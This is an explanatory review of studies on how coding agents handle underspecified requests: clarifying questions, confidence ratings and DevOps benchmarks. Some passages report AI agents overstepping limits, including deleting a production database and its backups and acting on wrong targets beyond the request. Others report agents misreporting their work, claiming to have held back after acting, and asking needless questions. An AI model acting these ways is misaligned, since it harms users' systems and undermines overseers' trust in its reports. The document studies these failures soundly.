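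GPT-5.2's whole gain on SWE-Bench Pro came from the 31 critical tasks, where its success rate rose from 0% to 71%. It had solved every divergent and benign task at least once without asking anything. This clean split suggests that the team classified the tasks using GPT-5.2's own attempts. If so, the gain is probably overstated, because some tasks will have been classified as critical only because GPT-5.2 was unlucky, and it might have solved them on a later try without help. Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 45% of the same critical tasks without being able to ask, so missing information that prevents one agent from solving a task may not prevent another.

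### Questions about harmless gaps

LHAW contains no complete requests, but its benign tasks are a reasonable substitute because the agents could fill in the missing information themselves. GPT-5.2 asked a question in 81% of its attempts on SWE-Bench Pro, where only 65% of the tasks were critical or divergent. Even if it asked in every attempt at those tasks, it must have asked in at least 46% of its attempts at the benign ones. The same calculation for MCP-Atlas gives at least 85%.

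Pu and colleagues also had a language model review the questions. The reviewing model judged that GPT-5.2 had asked for too much in 38% of the attempts where it asked anything, compared with 8% to 22% for the other models.

Telling an agent that the user is busy makes it ask fewer questions but doesn't make it much better at choosing them. With its usual instructions on MCP-Atlas, Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked 186 questions, and the answers raised its average progress on the tasks by 23.3 percentage points. When the instructions described a busy executive whom it should interrupt only to prevent a factual failure, it asked 124 questions and gained 16.7 points. The number of questions fell by 33% and the benefit by 28%, so Claude dropped useful questions almost as readily as needless ones.

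The harm from a missing detail also depends on whether the task omits it or refers to it vaguely. When Pu and colleagues tested Gemini 3 Flash on TheAgentCompany, it solved 30% of tasks with a detail deleted and 19% with the detail replaced by a vague phrase such as "the file". They suggest that a vague phrase encourages a confident wrong guess, while an omission is easier to notice. The date parser's "the fallback value" is a vague phrase of this kind.

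### Which details help to fix a bug

Running each task several times to learn whether a detail matters is impractical during ordinary work. An agent could instead use general knowledge about which kinds of detail tend to matter. In *Asking What Matters*, Vijayvargiya, Viswanathan and Neubig (2026) tried to learn which kinds tend to matter in bug reports and feature requests.

Researchers sorted the information in SWE-bench Verified issues into six categories, such as error messages, expected behaviour and software versions, then had GPT-5 rewrite the issues with some categories left out. On a sample of 700 rewritten issues, an agent running the open-weight model Seed OSS 36B solved 23.7%, compared with 43.8% when it had the full text.

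To estimate how much each category contributed to success, the team trained a model to predict success from the categories present, then calculated *Shapley values*. A category's Shapley value is the average change in the prediction when that category is added to each possible combination of the others. For example, if the only categories were error messages and expected behaviour, and an error message raised predicted success by 20 points on its own and by 10 points when the expected behaviour was already known, its Shapley value would be 15 points.

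Error information had the highest average value, at 0.183, followed by implementation details at 0.098. Expected behaviour scored 0.057 and references to outside material 0.036. Error messages may help because they often point to the faulty file or function. But the confidence intervals overlap, so the order is only suggestive. The team also averaged absolute values, so a high score means that a category affects the prediction, but not that it always improves it.

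Vijayvargiya and colleagues argue that the details people most often leave out are not the ones that matter most, but the paper's evidence for this is inconsistent. Its text says that expected behaviour is missing from 65% of poorly specified issues and error information from 33%, while its table reverses these figures. If the table is right, error information is both the most commonly missing category and the most useful one to ask about.

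### Asking for things the user can supply

A question about an important detail is useless if the user can't answer it. Vijayvargiya and colleagues counted a question as answerable if the full issue contained the answer and the shortened version did not. Among questions written by GPT-5 and GPT-5 nano, the answerable ones were more often about something the user could copy or observe, such as an error trace, a version number, a ten-line example or a command's output, while the unanswerable ones were more often about the program's internal workings. These differences were statistically significant but small.

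The team used both findings to train CLARITI, a question-asking model with 8 billion parameters. During training, the score for a set of questions was

r = ¼ (non-redundancy + diversity + answerability + relevance).

The non-redundancy part of the score penalises questions that the issue already answers, and the diversity part penalises questions that would suit any issue. The relevance part gives more credit to categories with higher Shapley values. A set of questions that does badly on an early part of the score gets nothing for the later parts.

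The test used 250 shortened issues. The same agent wrote all the code, and only the source of the questions changed.

| Source of questions | Issues solved | Questions per issue |
|---|---|---|
| None | 22.4% | 0 |
| GPT-5 nano | 29.6% | 5.2 |
| GPT-5 | 35.6% | 5.1 |
| CLARITI | 36.8% | 3.0 |
| None, full issue supplied | 41.6% | 0 |

CLARITI did about as well as GPT-5 with 41% fewer questions. It solved only three more issues than GPT-5, a difference that could easily be chance. It asked about 21 questions for each extra issue solved, compared with about 39 for GPT-5. Under the earlier time assumptions, answering even 21 questions one at a time would take the user longer than the time saved.

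Only about 37% of the questions from either model were answerable, so CLARITI's advantage came mainly from asking fewer questions and aiming more of them at errors. When the team removed answerability from the training score, success fell to 24.4%, but the share of answerable questions fell only from 37% to 34%. GPT-5 nano's questions were also 34% answerable, and the agent solved 29.6% of issues with them. The team's conclusion that unanswerable questions harm the agent's work is therefore doubtful.

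As in HiL-Bench, every issue had something missing, so the test can't measure how often a model asks questions when it already has all the information it needs. For one issue, though, CLARITI asked nothing, while GPT-5 and GPT-5 nano wrote only useless questions.

### Writing a program for each answer

*CONTRA* tests each question on the given task instead of relying on general knowledge about categories. It first has the model list as many questions as it can, merging duplicates and stopping when two rounds in a row produce nothing new. The model also writes two plausible answers to each question.

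A question has to pass three checks. First, it must concern what the program should do. Second, the description must not already answer it. To reject a question as already answered, the model has to cite text that supports one answer and rules out the other. Third, the model writes three programs for each of the question's two possible answers and runs all six on at least seven inputs that are valid under both answers. An output counts as stable if at least two of the three programs for an answer produce it. The question passes if the two answers lead to different stable outputs on at least one input.

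For the date parser, one question might be whether the fallback value is None or an empty string. On the input "hello", three programs would return None and three an empty string, so the question would pass. A question about whether to store the month names in a list or a dictionary would fail, because the output would be the same either way.

This check can find gaps that ClarifyGPT misses, because the model has to write programs for both answers even if it would always choose None on its own. Requiring two of three programs to agree also makes a single coding mistake less likely to trigger a question. But *CONTRA* can test only the questions the model generates, and the user may not care about a difference in behaviour that it finds.

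After each reply, the model reviews the remaining questions, since one answer may settle several of them. It either picks another question or stops, and it can ask at most five.

### How well the filter works

*CONTRA*'s tests used the same 419 altered and 80 complete problems from *ClarifyCodeBench* as the earlier test of Edwards and Schuster's split system. Two annotators made the altered problems by deleting one to three necessary facts from each. In one altered problem, the task is to find "the square of A + B", which could mean (A + B)² or A² + B. For each deleted fact, the annotators wrote the question that would recover it. Precision and recall again measure how well a method's questions match the annotators' questions.

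The table gives the results as percentages. The first two rows are averages over GPT-5-mini, GPT-5.5, Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The other three rows use Qwen3.8-27B.

| Method | Precision | Recall | F1 | Complete tasks with a question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ClarifyGPT, four models | 16.6 | 28.3 | 20.4 | not reported |
| CONTRA, four models | 45.4 | 38.0 | 41.2 | not reported |
| Claude Code | 20.9 | 6.3 | 9.6 | 5.0 |
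| OpenHands | 14.3 | 8.4 | 10.6 | 32.5 |
| CONTRA | 19.1 | 20.7 | 19.9 | 5.0 |

Averaged over the four models, *CONTRA* found more of the gaps than ClarifyGPT and asked far fewer irrelevant questions. With Qwen, it found about three times as many gaps as Claude Code and, like Claude Code, asked questions on only 4 of the 80 complete tasks. Because there were only 80 complete tasks, its actual rate of false alarms could plausibly be anywhere from 1% to 12%.

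A method can have a low false alarm rate on complete tasks and still ask many questions. The 419 altered problems have 690 gaps. The precision and recall imply that *CONTRA* with Qwen asked about 750 questions, roughly 600 of which matched none of those gaps. Claude Code asked about 200, of which about 160 matched none. Some of the unmatched questions may have been reasonable, but a user would still have had to read them.

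Running programs improved precision less than the other filters did. With GPT-5-mini, the full method reached 36% precision. Precision fell to 28% without the program check, 26% without the check for questions the description already answers, and 21% without the review after each reply. The program check also discarded some good questions, since removing it raised recall from 35% to 39%.

Better questions made little difference to the finished programs. With GPT-5.5, simply prompting the model to ask gave 15% recall and 62.5% pass@1. *CONTRA* raised recall to 37%, but pass@1 only to 64.6%. ClarifyGPT reached 64.0% pass@1 with much less precise questions. The model may guess many of the deleted facts correctly, perhaps with help from the examples in the problems. Other problems may be too hard even with the answers, or may have a second gap that nobody asked about. A question can therefore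 address a real gap and change how the program behaves without affecting whether the program is correct.

### Goals, context and constraints

In *AM-BENCH*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) estimated how much asking questions could help with different kinds of missing information. They wrote seven versions of each of 48 command-line and office tasks. One version was complete. In each of the others, the goal, the context (such as which data to use) or a constraint (such as which files the agent must not open) was missing or ambiguous. They ran five models in four harnesses, with 20,160 runs in total.

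Nobody answered the agents' questions. If an agent asked something, Huang and colleagues replaced its result with the average result of the same model and harness on the complete version:

estimated success = (1 − C)J + CF,

where C is 1 if the agent asked and 0 if it didn't, J is 1 if the run succeeded, and F is the success rate on the complete task. This assumes that any question, however poor, would have brought the agent everything it needed, so the estimates are probably optimistic.

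| Problem with the request | Success observed | Success estimated with answers | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal ambiguous | 25.0% | 31.6% | 6.6 |
| Goal missing | 12.5% | 36.6% | 24.1 |
| Context ambiguous | 27.8% | 34.4% | 6.6 |
| Context missing | 19.4% | 29.1% | 9.6 |
| Constraint ambiguous | 33.7% | 36.8% | 3.1 |
| Constraint missing | 0.0% | 3.2% | 3.2 |

Questions seem to help most when the goal is missing and least when a constraint is missing. The gain for constraints is small because few runs asked a question, so the answers could still be valuable. When a constraint was missing, every run failed, so the whole estimated gain comes from the runs that asked. The agents succeeded 76.5% of the time on the complete tasks, so a gain of 3.2 points implies that only about 4% of the runs asked. If every agent had asked, the same formula would give 76.5%.

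The agents finished the work in 77.5% of the runs with a missing constraint, but always broke the unstated rule. An agent can tell that it is stuck if it doesn't know the goal, but it can finish without noticing anything wrong if it was never told about a restriction. A harness could handle some of these cases by requiring approval before risky actions, whether or not the agent notices that information is missing.

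### Early questions and gaps that appear late

The value of a question also depends on when the agent asks it. *The 2× Rework Tax* (2026), a post on Daniel Vaughan's blog, describes a study by Jiang, Cheng and colleagues of 3,553 real coding-agent sessions. When users stated a requirement after the agent had begun editing, it led to about twice as much rework as comparable edits that didn't involve a new requirement. This favours asking early, but an early question would have prevented the rework only if the user already knew the answer.

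Asking questions earlier wouldn't prevent all rework either. In one session from *SWE-chat* (2026), the collection that Jiang and colleagues used, the agent kept changing the wrong animation setting even after the user corrected it.

Users often add requirements as they go. *Harvesting SWE Benchmarks from Wild Vibe Coding Sessions* (2026) found that 87.6% of tasks reconstructed from real sessions drew requirements from at least one message after the first. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang et al., 2026) similarly found in 11,579 sessions that developers rarely specify a task fully at the start. Some of these users could probably have answered a question at the start, while others may have decided what they wanted only after seeing the first version.

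In *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026) measured how quickly an answer becomes less useful as the agent works. On 84 of the LHAW tasks, they supplied the missing detail at a set point in the work, whether or not the agent had asked for it. The table shows the percentage of tasks solved in at least one of three attempts. "Input" means a data source, file or tool that the agent needs.

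| Tasks and missing detail | Never supplied | Supplied at 10% | Supplied at 50% | Supplied at 90% | Full request |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MCP-Atlas, goal | 40 | 78 | 44 | 39 | 80 |
| MCP-Atlas, input | 33 | 46 | 36 | 25 | 57 |
| SWE-Bench Pro, goal | 46 | 86 | 67 | 71 | 83 |
| SWE-Bench Pro, input | 63 | 100 | 79 | 75 | 83 |
| SWE-Bench Pro, constraint | 56 | 81 | 74 | 68 | 81 |

On MCP-Atlas, learning the goal halfway through a run was almost useless. But on SWE-Bench Pro, which tests software tasks, agents solved clearly more tasks with an answer 90% of the way through than with no answer. This contradicts Gulati and colleagues' conclusion that answers in the second half of a run leave agents worse off than never asking. Code is usually easy to revise, so a late answer may create extra work without ruining the result. However, the software sample has only 18 tasks, and some were so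 short that every answer arrived at the agent's first action.

Agents can look at the materials first and still ask their questions early. *SWE-Clar* (2026) tests agents on building new software for a simulated client. They did better when they inspected the materials, asked all their questions and then wrote the code than when they could keep asking while coding. One possible reason is that agents who ask while coding confuse their old assumptions with the new answers.

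An agent can often get most of the benefit of both approaches by reading the project first and asking just before its first edit. Reading creates no code to redo, and it can answer some questions and raise others, such as which of the seven similar rating columns in HiL-Bench to use. If the agent notices a gap only while coding, a late question is probably still worth asking on a software task.

Some choices will go unnoticed until the code is finished, so a version of *CONTRA* for Claude Code reviews the changes afterwards and lists decisions that the request left open. On 40 small tasks, it found 262 decisions, 44% of which the coding agent had not mentioned in its own account. That is an average of more than six per task, even though half of the tasks were fully specified, so a developer would need some way to tell which decisions deserve attention.

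## Confidence ratings shown to developers

An agent can also report how confident it is and let the developer decide what to do. Cognition's coding agent, Devin, has rated its confidence on tasks in the issue trackers Linear and Jira as red, orange or green since April 2025 (Cognition release notes, 2025). A month later, *Devin 2.1* (Cognition, 2025) extended the ratings to ordinary work sessions.

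### Devin's green, yellow and red

In the May 2025 version, Devin gave a rating at the start of a session, after making a plan, and whenever it answered a question about the code. Cognition presents the rating as Devin's confidence that it can complete the task. Devin carried on automatically if the rating was green, but asked questions and waited for the developer to approve its plan if the rating was yellow or red. The developer could raise the rating by answering the questions or giving other guidance.

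Cognition gave two reasons for the feature. Devin sometimes wasted time and money on tasks beyond its abilities, and many requests lacked enough detail. The first reason concerns implementation confidence and the second concerns task confidence, but the rating covers both.

The ratings still exist for tickets (the entries in an issue tracker). In its guide to planning a backlog, Cognition describes how a team can select many tickets at once and have Devin comment on each without writing any code. Each comment contains a colour, the relevant files, a plan and any open questions. Green means Devin can do the work alone. Yellow means it has specific questions, and answering them will often turn the rating green. Red means the ticket is best given to a human engineer. A team can also have a green label start a second Devin session automatically, so that coding can begin without anyone reading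 the comment.

It is less clear whether the colours still control ordinary sessions. Cognition's *Interactive Planning*, the guide to those sessions, doesn't mention ratings. Devin waits thirty seconds for feedback on its plan and then proceeds, unless the developer tells it to wait for approval.

### What "twice as likely" leaves open

Cognition described the ratings as "highly correlated" with success. In its own data, green tasks were twice as likely as red ones to end in a merged pull request (a proposed change that the project accepts). It published no other figure to support the ratings, and the announcement doesn't give the number of tasks, the success rate for any colour, or how yellow tasks compared.

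A rating can be much more or less useful even if green tasks are always twice as likely as red ones to end in a merge. Suppose Devin gives equal numbers of green and red ratings. If 90% of green tasks and 45% of red ones end in a merge, the rating has an AUROC of 0.76. A developer can mostly trust green, but if a team gives every red task to an engineer, Devin could have finished nearly half of those tasks. If the rates are 20% and 10%, the AUROC is only 0.60, and four out of five green tasks fail.

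The rating may also affect the outcome it predicts. A developer might abandon a red task early, or review a green one less strictly. If a task starts red and turns green after the developer answers a question, the result depends on which rating Cognition counted. A merged pull request is a reasonable sign that the developer got something useful, but it doesn't prove that the code is correct.

None of this shows how well the ratings detect missing context. To show this, Cognition would have to report how many incomplete tickets got a green rating, and how many complete ones got a yellow rating and a needless question.

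### Forecasts before, during and after the work

The evidence is better on whether agents in general can forecast their own success. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-5.2-Codex, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 on 100 random tasks from SWE-Bench Pro. One agent attempted each task, and a separate agent running the same model estimated the chance of success. The second agent could read the project but not change it or run any code.

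The model made its first estimate before the agent started work, using only the task and the project. It made further estimates at 25%, 50% and 75% of the agent's steps, using the record so far. After the work, it reviewed the finished change twice, once when asked to judge whether the change was correct and once when asked to look for bugs first.

The table compares average forecasts with actual success rates. The forecasts made before the work and after the search for bugs are calculated from the overconfidence figures that Kaddour and colleagues report, so they may be off by a point.

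| Model | Actual success | Forecast before | Forecast after | Forecast after looking for bugs | AUROC: before / after / bugs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 70% | 73% | 61% | 0.62 / 0.58 / 0.55 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 99% | 77% | 62% | 0.53 / 0.51 / 0.57 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 64% | 61% | 47% | 0.64 / 0.55 / 0.64 |

All the forecasts were far too high. Gemini's forecasts before it started work averaged 99%, so it would have approved almost every task. The AUROC figures show that the forecasts also did little to distinguish the tasks the models solved from the ones they didn't.

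For all three models, the forecast made before the work separated successes from failures slightly better than the ordinary review of the finished change. Kaddour and colleagues suggest that the review does worse because a plausible-looking change raises the reviewer's confidence. None of the differences is statistically significant, though. With only 22 to 35 successes per model, the 95% interval for GPT's forecasts before the work runs from 0.50 to 0.75, so those forecasts may be no better than guessing.

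Combining the models' predictions didn't help either. In 87% of cases, all three models predicted the same outcome, success or failure, before the work began, but only 13% of those shared predictions were right. As with the sampled programs in earlier sections, predictions can match because every model has made the same mistake.

### Doubts during the work

A warning halfway through a task would be valuable if it came mainly on tasks that were going wrong. Kaddour and colleagues found that forecasts of success fell as the work went on. Claude's average dropped from 58% at the first checkpoint to 37% and then 17%, which was below its actual success rate. GPT's fell from 67% to 47%.

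However, the forecasts fell about as much on tasks the models solved as on tasks they failed, and the averages for the two groups were within five percentage points of each other at each checkpoint. Claude's forecasts fell more on the tasks it solved (46 points) than on those it failed (38 points). Gemini was a partial exception, since its AUROC rose from 0.49 to 0.64 between the first checkpoint and the second. If a harness had stopped Claude and called a developer whenever the forecast fell sharply, it would have interrupted successful attempts at least as often as failed ones.

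In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (2025), Barkan, Black and Sourbut found the opposite trend. They ran ten OpenAI and Claude models on 499 tasks from SWE-bench Verified and asked each model to forecast its chance of success after every tool call. The Claude Sonnet models became more confident as they worked, and only GPT-4o became substantially less overconfident. The results probably differ partly because the working agent made these forecasts itself, while Kaddour and colleagues had a separate agent look for signs of confusion. The models and tasks also differed.

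At first, the Sonnet models' confidence rose faster on tasks they would eventually solve than on tasks they would fail, so the AUROC improved. It then fell below its starting value as confidence on the failing tasks caught up. A rating taken after some exploration may therefore be more useful than one taken at the start or near the end, at least for these models.

### Looking for bugs first

Asking the reviewer to search for bugs reduced overconfidence by 13 to 15 percentage points compared with an ordinary review. If a tool showed a green light for any forecast of 70% or more, the ordinary review would have given a green light to 72% of the failed changes and the bug search to 45%, on average across the three models. The bug search cost $0.52 per task, compared with $0.23 for the ordinary review.

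GPT's forecasts improved only because the search for bugs lowered them overall. They fell by 11 points on successful changes and 12 on failed ones, so the search didn't help to tell the two apart. A simple formula fitted to past results corrected the forecasts far better, reducing the average gap between forecast and actual success to 0.01, compared with 0.30 for the search for bugs. But a well-calibrated forecast can still be useless for ranking tasks.

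Forecasts from the other two models fell more on failures than on successes (18 points versus 5 for Gemini, and 16 versus 8 for Claude). This suggests that the search found real problems, although with so few tasks the differences could be due to chance.

### Deciding whether to take a job

A forecast matters most when someone has to decide whether to attempt a task. Barkan and colleagues tested how models make this decision by offering them nine contracts, each to solve a short Python problem from BigCodeBench. A model that accepted a contract earned $1 if its program worked and lost $1 if it didn't, while declining cost nothing. Before each decision, the models saw the results of their earlier contracts.

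If p is the chance of success, the expected profit from accepting is

p × $1 − (1 − p) × $1 = $(2p − 1),

so a model should accept only when p is above 50%. At these stakes, an agent that forecasts 73% expects to make 46 cents per contract. If its true success rate is 35%, as GPT-5.2-Codex's was in the other study, it will lose 30 cents.

Barkan and colleagues chose the contracts so that each model could solve half of them. Accepting every contract or declining every contract would therefore earn nothing on average, while accepting only the solvable ones would earn an average of 50 cents per contract. GPT-4.1 kept accepting nearly as many contracts as at the start and earned about nothing. By the fifth contract, Claude Sonnet 3.5 had learned to accept only about half, and its profits rose.

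Sonnet hadn't become any better at telling which problems it could solve. It had some ability from the beginning, but this was of little use while it accepted almost everything. Moving the threshold for accepting problems can make a weak forecast useful. For example, a model that accepts 70% of the problems it can solve and 50% of those it can't will earn 0.5 × 0.7 − 0.5 × 0.5, or 10 cents per contract.

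The models' decisions were mostly sensible given their own forecasts, and the losses came from forecasts that were too high. Every model remained overconfident even after repeated failures. Newer and larger models weren't generally better at forecasting, although successive Claude models improved. Barkan and colleagues switched off extended reasoning for this experiment because a model might otherwise solve the problem before giving its forecast. In the SWE-bench experiment, the models that reasoned were no better at forecasting than the others.

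The right threshold depends on the stakes, as it does for asking questions. If a successful attempt saves a developer three hours and a failed one wastes one hour, any attempt with more than a 25% chance of success is worth making. If success saves one hour and failure wastes three, the threshold is 75%. A fixed boundary between green and yellow can't suit both cases, and developers who see only the colour can't apply a different boundary because they don't have the number.

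### Calibration in the code editor

In *Does In-IDE Calibration of Large Language Models work at Scale?*, Koohestani, Sergeyuk and colleagues (2025) worked with three design experts and 153 professional developers to find out how an editor should show the reliability of suggested code. The developers clearly preferred colour-coded indicators without numbers, placed where they were already working. This preference doesn't show that the indicators help developers make better decisions. Koohestani and colleagues cite earlier work in which highlighting the words a model was least sure of didn't improve results.

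The same study tested whether calibration would make the underlying scores more reliable for code completion, in which the editor suggests the next piece of code as a developer types. It is the largest study in this section, with six months of data from more than 24 million interactions on over 750,000 devices.

The raw confidence score was the geometric mean of the probabilities the model gave to each token in its suggestion. Koohestani and colleagues adjusted it with Platt scaling, which fits an S-shaped curve that converts raw scores into probabilities. To fit the curve, they hid parts of about 20,000 existing code examples, had the model fill them in, and measured how close each suggestion came to the original:

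Y = 1 − (number of edits needed) / (length of the longer text).

If a suggestion and the original are both 20 characters long and differ in five of them, Y is 0.75. In the editor data, the corresponding measure was how much of a suggestion the developer kept.

On average, the general calibration didn't make the scores predict more reliably what developers kept. Calibrating separately for each user or project could help a little, but mainly for the most active users, because it needs a lot of data on each person.

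The poor result for general calibration isn't surprising. A rising curve can correct scores that are all too high, but it leaves them in the same order, so it can't make the model better at telling good suggestions from bad ones. A model may also give a good suggestion a low probability because there were several good ways to write the code. And a developer may reject correct code because the model lacked information about what they had in mind.

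Mistakes also do less harm in code completion than in agent work, because a developer sees a suggested line immediately and can easily ignore it. With an agent, a misleading green rating may lead to an hour of wasted work and a long review.

### How developers respond to repeated prompts

A warning is useful only if the developer pays attention to it. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), an analysis of how people use Claude Code, provides some evidence on this. Claude Code asks for permission before each action by default. Users with fewer than 50 sessions turned on full automatic approval in about 20% of their sessions, while those with around 750 sessions did so in more than 40%.

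Experienced users still paid some attention, though. They interrupted Claude in about 9% of turns (a turn is one stretch of work between messages from the user), compared with 5% for people who had used it for about ten sessions. Anthropic interprets this as experienced users letting the agent work and stepping in when something goes wrong. Some may also have changed the default because it didn't suit them, rather than because they were tired of it.

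Permission requests aren't warnings about missing context, so we can't infer from them how many such warnings a developer would tolerate. But the pattern is a reason to be careful with routine interruptions. If needless questions made a developer careless, an answer might prevent only 40% of the loss from a wrong guess instead of 80%. The threshold for asking in the earlier example would then rise from about 10% to 21%.

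Anthropic also looked at when Claude Code stops of its own accord. On the most complex tasks, it asked for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest ones, and more often than users interrupted it. The most common reasons for stopping were:

- to offer a choice between approaches (35%)
- to gather diagnostic information or test results (21%)
- to clarify a vague or incomplete request (13%)
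- to ask for missing credentials or access (12%)
- to get approval before acting (11%).

The share could be anywhere from 13% to about 80%, depending on which of these count as missing context. For instance, only the user may be able to choose between two approaches, or the user may not care which is used.

Users' interruptions are just as hard to interpret. The most common reason, at 32%, was to provide missing technical context or corrections. Some of these must be cases where Claude should have asked for information, and others are ordinary mistakes that the user noticed, but the category doesn't separate them.

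The figures come from around half a million interruptions and half a million completed turns, but Claude classified them, and privacy rules kept Anthropic from checking the conversations by hand. Anthropic acknowledges that Claude may stop at the wrong moments or ask unnecessary questions. The study shows that Claude asks more on harder tasks, but it does not measure how many of its questions were needed or how often it failed to ask when it should have.

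### Why one rating can't tell the user what to do

A developer who sees a low rating can, for example, supply more information or give the task to another tool or a person. The right choice depends on why the rating is low. In the table, two tasks have the same 38% chance of an acceptable result. The last two columns show what would happen if the developer answered the agent's question or instead switched to an ideal tool that never makes coding mistakes.

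| Task | Right reading | Correct code for that reading | Chance of acceptance | After an answer | With the ideal tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Date parser with no fallback value | 40% | 95% | 38% | 95% | 40% |
| Hard problem with a complete description | 100% | 38% | 38% | 38% | 100% |

A perfectly calibrated rating would be the same for both tasks, so better calibration can't show the user which response to choose. Separate scores like Wagner's might, but nobody has yet shown that they work for code.

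In two cases from Kaddour and colleagues' study, the explanation was much more useful than the percentage. In the first, an agent had to add a dark-mode setting to a web browser. Before the work, the forecast chance of success was 45%, and the agent explained that the biggest risk was not knowing the exact name that Chromium, the browser's engine, uses for the setting. A developer could have looked that up. After the work, the reviewer judged the change sound and raised the forecast to 82%, but the change failed. In the second case, a change to a library catalogue was supposed to make search results include a new identifier. The reviewer that looked for bugs gave it 25% because another part of the code would still leave the identifier out. That needed a code fix, and no answer from the user would have helped.

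Devin's ticket comments partly deal with this by listing open questions next to the colour and using yellow for questions and red for work that should go to a person. But a task that is both unclear and too hard still gets only one colour. If a ticket for the date parser came out red because its overall chance of success was low, the team would assign an engineer when a one-word answer would have been enough. If a hard ticket came out yellow, answering the questions might turn it green without making Devin any more able to do the work. Cognition could check for this by comparing the success rates of tickets that started green and tickets that turned green after an answer, but it hasn't published such a comparison.

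Cognition's code review feature in Devin labels suspected bugs in a finished change by confidence level, which is closer to a score for the answer than for the request. GitLab's *Plan readiness scoring* is a draft design for a score that would show whether a plan is ready for an agent to carry out. The score might consider whether the plan has acceptance criteria (conditions that the finished work must meet) and how many decisions are still pending. For the date parser, an unresolved decision about the fallback value would lower the score even if the code was easy to write. GitLab hasn't yet decided what the score will include or how to calculate it, so no results show whether it would detect a missing value that the plan's author never thought to mention.

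## Unclear instructions on live systems

In most of the tests so far, a wrong guess produced a draft that a developer could reject before using it. An agent with access to a running system can do harm before anyone sees its work. In 2026, an agent working on a company's test environment reportedly deleted the production database and its backups. The user's instructions had not confined it to the test environment.

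*Coding Agents Are Guessing* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) cites this incident as a reason for building UnderSpecBench, a benchmark that tests how coding agents handle vague requests in DevOps (releasing software and keeping it running).

### How the requests vary

UnderSpecBench has 69 families of routine tasks, such as deleting an old branch of a project, rolling back a release or silencing an alert. Ji and colleagues based each family on a documented incident, a known security flaw or the documented behaviour of a tool. Some of the tasks that delete data, for example, draw on GitLab's accidental deletion of its production database in 2017.

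For each family, the team wrote one fully clear request by hand and then swapped phrases to change three properties:

- **Intent (four levels):** how clearly the user states what to do. The vaguer versions also hint that the agent is working on a production system.
- **Target (four levels):** how clearly the request identifies the object to change. The clearest version gives a unique name, while the vaguest might say "the old one" when several objects fit.
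- **Potential damage (two levels):** whether a mistake would stay in a contained area or affect a shared or production system and be impossible to undo.

This gives 4 × 4 × 2 = 32 versions of each task, for a total of 2,208 requests. The system and the correct action stay the same in all 32, so only the wording can explain a difference in behaviour. The agents worked in isolated containers and didn't need approval for their commands.

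A program compares the system before and after each run. A *safe success* means the agent did what the user intended and nothing more. A *wrong target* means it changed a different object from the one the user meant. *Beyond the request* means it did more than the task needed, for instance by using a command that deletes too much. A run can have both errors.

If the agent took no action, a language model reads the agent's final message and classifies the run as clarification (the agent asked a question the user could answer), refusal, or deferral (the agent stopped after an analysis, a plan or a trial run). Empty output is a separate category. A human annotator agreed with the model on 85 of 100 cases.

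### What the agents did

The table gives the results as percentages of all runs. "Either error" counts a run once even if the agent made both errors.

| Harness and model | Safe success | Either error | Wrong target | Beyond request | Clarified | Deferred | Refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenCode, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 19.8 | 27.9 | 15.8 | 26.0 | 38.3 | 10.4 | 2.2 |
| OpenCode, Codex-5.1-mini | 25.3 | 32.2 | 20.3 | 31.0 | 10.5 | 25.7 | 2.5 |
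| OpenCode, DeepSeek-v4 | 36.8 | 46.3 | 31.8 | 44.4 | 1.7 | 4.2 | 0.0 |
| Claude Code, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 21.4 | 27.0 | 13.1 | 24.9 | 44.5 | 7.0 | 0.0 |
| Codex, Codex-5.1-mini | 15.5 | 32.6 | 24.3 | 31.4 | 31.8 | 18.6 | 0.2 |

Every configuration made errors more often than it succeeded safely. The paper's abstract reports errors in 55.8% to 67.8% of runs, but those percentages cover only the runs in which the agent acted. DeepSeek-v4 had both the most safe successes and the most errors, because it acted in 83% of runs and almost never asked a question.

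Ji and colleagues don't report how often the models produced empty output. The categories in the table leave out 11% of DeepSeek's runs and less than 4% of each other model's runs, and many of these may be empty.

Codex-5.1-mini asked for clarification three times as often in Codex as in OpenCode, perhaps because Codex has a dedicated tool for asking. Ji and colleagues therefore recommend harnesses with such a tool. But the model's error rate was almost the same in both, and its safe successes were lower in Codex, at 15.5% compared with 25.3% in OpenCode. The extra questions seem to have replaced correct actions and deferrals rather than mistakes. Many of them may still have been reasonable, since an agent that guesses correctly from a vague request does so by luck.

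### Unclear targets and signs of danger

Unclear targets caused by far the most harm. When the request named a unique object, 67.9% of the runs in which an agent acted were safe successes, and in 9.6% the agent acted on a wrong target. With the vaguest targets, only 8.6% were safe successes, and in 75.1% the agent acted on a wrong target. Vague intent had a smaller effect, lowering safe successes from 50.9% to 29.4%.

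The agents did ask more questions as the target became less clear. Ji and colleagues suggest this is because an agent can see the candidates and ask which one the user means, but has nothing so specific to ask about when the intention is vague. Claude Code with Haiku still acted on 36% of the requests with the vaguest targets, and DeepSeek on 81%. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a similar case inside the company. A user said "cancel my job", and the agent tried to delete the job with the most similar name, which could have belonged to someone else.

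Signs of greater danger hardly changed the agents' behaviour. Across all configurations, they acted on 65.5% of requests with low potential damage and 64.0% of those with high potential damage. Even if the whole drop came from the half of the requests with the vaguest targets, where danger gives an agent more reason to hesitate, it would be only about 3 points there.

These figures may slightly understate how much the agents responded to danger. The versions with vaguer intent also hint at a production system, so some of the agents' caution on those versions could be a response to risk.

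*AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found much the same pattern in a broader set of agents. It tested 17 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, on 263 sound tasks paired with flawed versions that an agent should not carry out. The agents correctly held back on 58.5% of flawed tasks that would have changed something and 61.8% of those that only asked for information. In 115 runs, an agent took the action or delivered the result and then claimed to have held back.

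In UnderSpecBench, how often agents went beyond the request also depended on the kind of system. They did so in 14% to 38% of runs when the task concerned a single object, such as a branch or a build file, 60% when it involved live deployments and traffic, and 77% when it involved infrastructure and monitoring. Tasks in the last two groups work through shared settings, so an agent that edits a setting to fix one service can affect other services too.

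### When the request is clear
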